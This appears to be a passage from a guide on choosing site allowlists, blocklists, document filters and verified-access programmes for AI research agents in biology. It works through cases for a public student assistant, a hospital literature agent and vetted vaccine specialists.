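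OpenAI introduced the site setting in February 2026 to produce "more accurate, credible reports", according to a release note reproduced in Devicebase's *Updates to deep research* (2026). An earlier help page, OpenAI's *Deep research*, recommended connected apps for work where credibility and traceability matter. Administrators can control who uses deep research and which apps it reads, but the current help page doesn't describe a way to impose a site list on everyone. Because users can turn the site limit off, it protects careful researchers from poor sources but does almost nothing to stop someone looking for hazardous ones.

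Anthropic also uses connectors to improve research quality. Its *Claude for Life Sciences* announced links to PubMed, Wiley's collection of peer-reviewed articles, and laboratory platforms such as Benchling, and presented them as ways to make Claude more useful to scientists. Later additions include Open Targets, a database for choosing drug targets, and the ClinicalTrials.gov registry of more than 500,000 studies (*Getting Started with Claude for Life Sciences* lists both). Adding a connector doesn't change the agent's other tools, so an operator who wants the agent to use only those databases also has to turn off web search.

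Elicit and Consensus built their literature-search services around indexes of research papers. This keeps out much of the web's unreliable material, but it does not separate safe papers from dangerous ones.

Some agents read too much for any reviewer to check page by page. Weidener and colleagues report that Kosmos, an agent from the non-profit FutureHouse that is available through the company Edison Scientific, analyses an average of 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code in a research cycle of up to 12 hours. If one paper in 1,000 were hazardous, an agent reading 1,500 independently chosen papers would have about a 78% chance of opening at least one. The code that Kosmos executes may also need its own network controls.

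### Verified access to biology models in 2026

The controls that developers call safety measures mostly determine which model answers a request and who may use that model. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier detects a restricted request, the system sends it to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an August update reduced these diversions by about 85% in the company's tests, mainly by letting through everyday health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

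Vetted professionals can avoid that limit through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives them Claude Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for research and development. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced that the first participants had enrolled, in partnership with the US government. At that point, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations.

OpenAI has separate programmes for its general models and for GPT-Rosalind, a model built for life-science research. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes an April launch limited to qualified US enterprise customers, and a September update opened the model to eligible organizations worldwide. These organizations must do legitimate research with clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users in secure environments.

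For the general models, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks for a verifiable identity and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The terms call for periodic access reviews, background checks where appropriate, and a named person to monitor insider threats. The customer must report suspected misuse or unauthorized access within 24 hours. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a scheme that gives select institutions more detailed answers in dual-use areas but still blocks content associated with weapons.

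Governments are becoming customers too. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will work on detecting outbreaks and developing vaccines, will have trusted access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*.

The published terms of these programmes don't mention a different list of websites for verified users. OpenAI restricted GPT-Rosalind while releasing a free plugin that connects its ordinary models to more than 50 public databases, literature sources and biology tools. Both companies seem to regard access to scientific sources mostly as a benefit, and to see more danger in what the model can do and which requests it will answer.

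An operator serving specialists therefore has to arrange verified model access and a broad enough source list separately. A virologist with verified access but a five-site allowlist will get franker answers, still drawn from those five sites. If the operator widens the list without enrolling in the developer's programme, the agent may find the right paper, but a classifier may then pass the question to a weaker model.

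### A decision procedure

1. List every way the agent can get outside text, including any shell, and restrict the routes that the site list does not cover. Note what the agent can do after reading, too. Anthropic has previewed a standard that lets Claude operate laboratory equipment, and an agent with that ability needs tighter controls than one that only writes reports.
2. Establish who can use the agent. The chance that an exposure leads to harm is probably highest with anonymous users, lower with an institution's own staff, and lowest with people whose identity and purpose somebody has checked.
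3. Describe the worst realistic outcome. If it is a wrong answer, choose the sources for accuracy and don't spend much on hazard controls. If it is mass casualties, use a document filter with either list.
4. Find out where the documents are. Take 100 recent questions and record which hosts held the answers, then ask a specialist how much of the relevant hazardous material is in journals. Use these answers, the filter's test results and a trial of both lists to estimate the price of a prevented exposure.
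5. Name the person who will maintain the list, and give them the hours. A neglected allowlist gradually loses useful sources, while a neglected blocklist gradually lets in more hazardous ones. If nobody can do the work, a short allowlist of stable databases is the safer default for a public agent.

The operator then chooses the allowlist if the price from step 4 is below the value suggested by steps 2 and 3, and the blocklist if it is above. The estimates will be rough, so it helps to recalculate with the chance of harm ten times higher and ten times lower. If the choice stays the same both times, the uncertainty doesn't matter much.

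### A public assistant for students

A public assistant for science students should have both an allowlist and a document filter. Anyone can use it, often anonymously, so preventing an exposure could be worth a great deal. Assuming the one-in-a-million chance from the pandemic example, even the $9,750 cost of adding an allowlist to a filter would be easy to justify. Students also lose less from an allowlist than researchers do, because encyclopedias, open textbooks, public-health agencies and PubMed abstracts answer most of their questions.

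The list should leave out the full text of research journals. Including it would let in the hazardous papers that matter most, and only a few students need a methods section, which they can get through a university library. Reviewing requests for exceptions is impractical when users are anonymous, but a staff member can look through the refused addresses each month and add hosts that many students needed.

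Restricting the sources won't make the model refuse harmful requests, since Yu and colleagues saw refusals fall even when Wikipedia was the only source. The assistant still needs a classifier on requests and answers. Fable 5's launch is a reasonable precedent for starting with a broad classifier and then narrowing it to reduce false alarms, although it also shows that a broad classifier can block many ordinary biology questions.

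A blocklist with a well-tested filter would be better for an assistant that also covers history, law and programming. Such an assistant needs thousands of small sites, and with an allowlist it might fail several hundred tasks in every 1,000. The strict allowlist could perhaps be kept for biology and chemistry questions. An allowlist would also be pointless if testing showed that the agent opened as many hazardous documents with it as without it.

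### A hospital's literature-review agent

A hospital should use an allowlist too, but mainly for accuracy. Its users are identifiable staff, and the most likely harm is a doctor acting on a false or outdated claim. The same break-even calculation applies, with wrong answers in place of hazardous exposures. If the agent fails 60 more tasks per 1,000 with the allowlist but gives 20 fewer wrong answers, the hospital loses 3 tasks and 45 minutes of staff time for each wrong answer it avoids. Most hospitals would accept that, because a doctor who gets no answer can ask a librarian.

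The list might contain PubMed, PubMed Central, ClinicalTrials.gov, drug regulators, bodies that publish treatment guidelines, and journals covered by the hospital's licences. The hospital could start quickly by using Anthropic's PubMed connector for healthcare organizations, which has more than 35 million items, and turning off general web search. The hospital's librarian is well placed to maintain the list and review exceptions. Open search of titles and abstracts would suit these users because they can open a missing document themselves.

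A retraction check is more useful here than a strict hazard filter. Doctors who treat poisonings and dangerous infections need papers it might withhold, so the filter should flag a suspect page for later review and let the doctor read it.

During an outbreak, the hospital should use a blocklist instead of the allowlist, because the newest information could be in local health notices and news reports. It should have that setting ready beforehand. The allowlist would also be the wrong choice if a trial with the hospital's own questions showed no reduction in wrong answers, or if requests for exceptions took weeks to process.

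### An agent for vetted specialists

Specialists in a sensitive field, such as a team developing vaccines against dangerous viruses, should have access to the open web with a short blocklist, a document filter and verified accounts. An allowlist gives them little protection because the documents they need are often the hazardous ones. These specialists also lose more than other users when an agent can't read protocols, supplier manuals and unpublished data.

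The filter should have at least two settings. For most dual-use papers, it can show a notice, record the reason for reading and let the text through. It should withhold working instructions for weapons from everyone, as OpenAI does in its answers even to approved institutions. The team can look for fake journals and sites that exist mainly to share dangerous instructions, and add them to the blocklist.

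Most of the remaining risk comes from stolen accounts, insiders and reports that leave the team. OpenAI's terms for trusted access are a fair template for managing them. Verifying every user is better than relying on one senior scientist to vouch for a whole laboratory. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a discount plan in which a verified principal investigator can add the lab's researchers, which is sensible for billing but too loose for access to hazardous material.

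The recommendation would change if the team's questions were sensitive. A web search sends the query to an outside company, and the query can reveal which virus a laboratory is working on and what has gone wrong. Such a team should run the agent on a fixed local collection inside a secure computing environment, with no web access, and have a person bring in new papers. The same applies if the agent runs experiments unattended, or if the institution can't keep the specialists' accounts separate from everyone else's.
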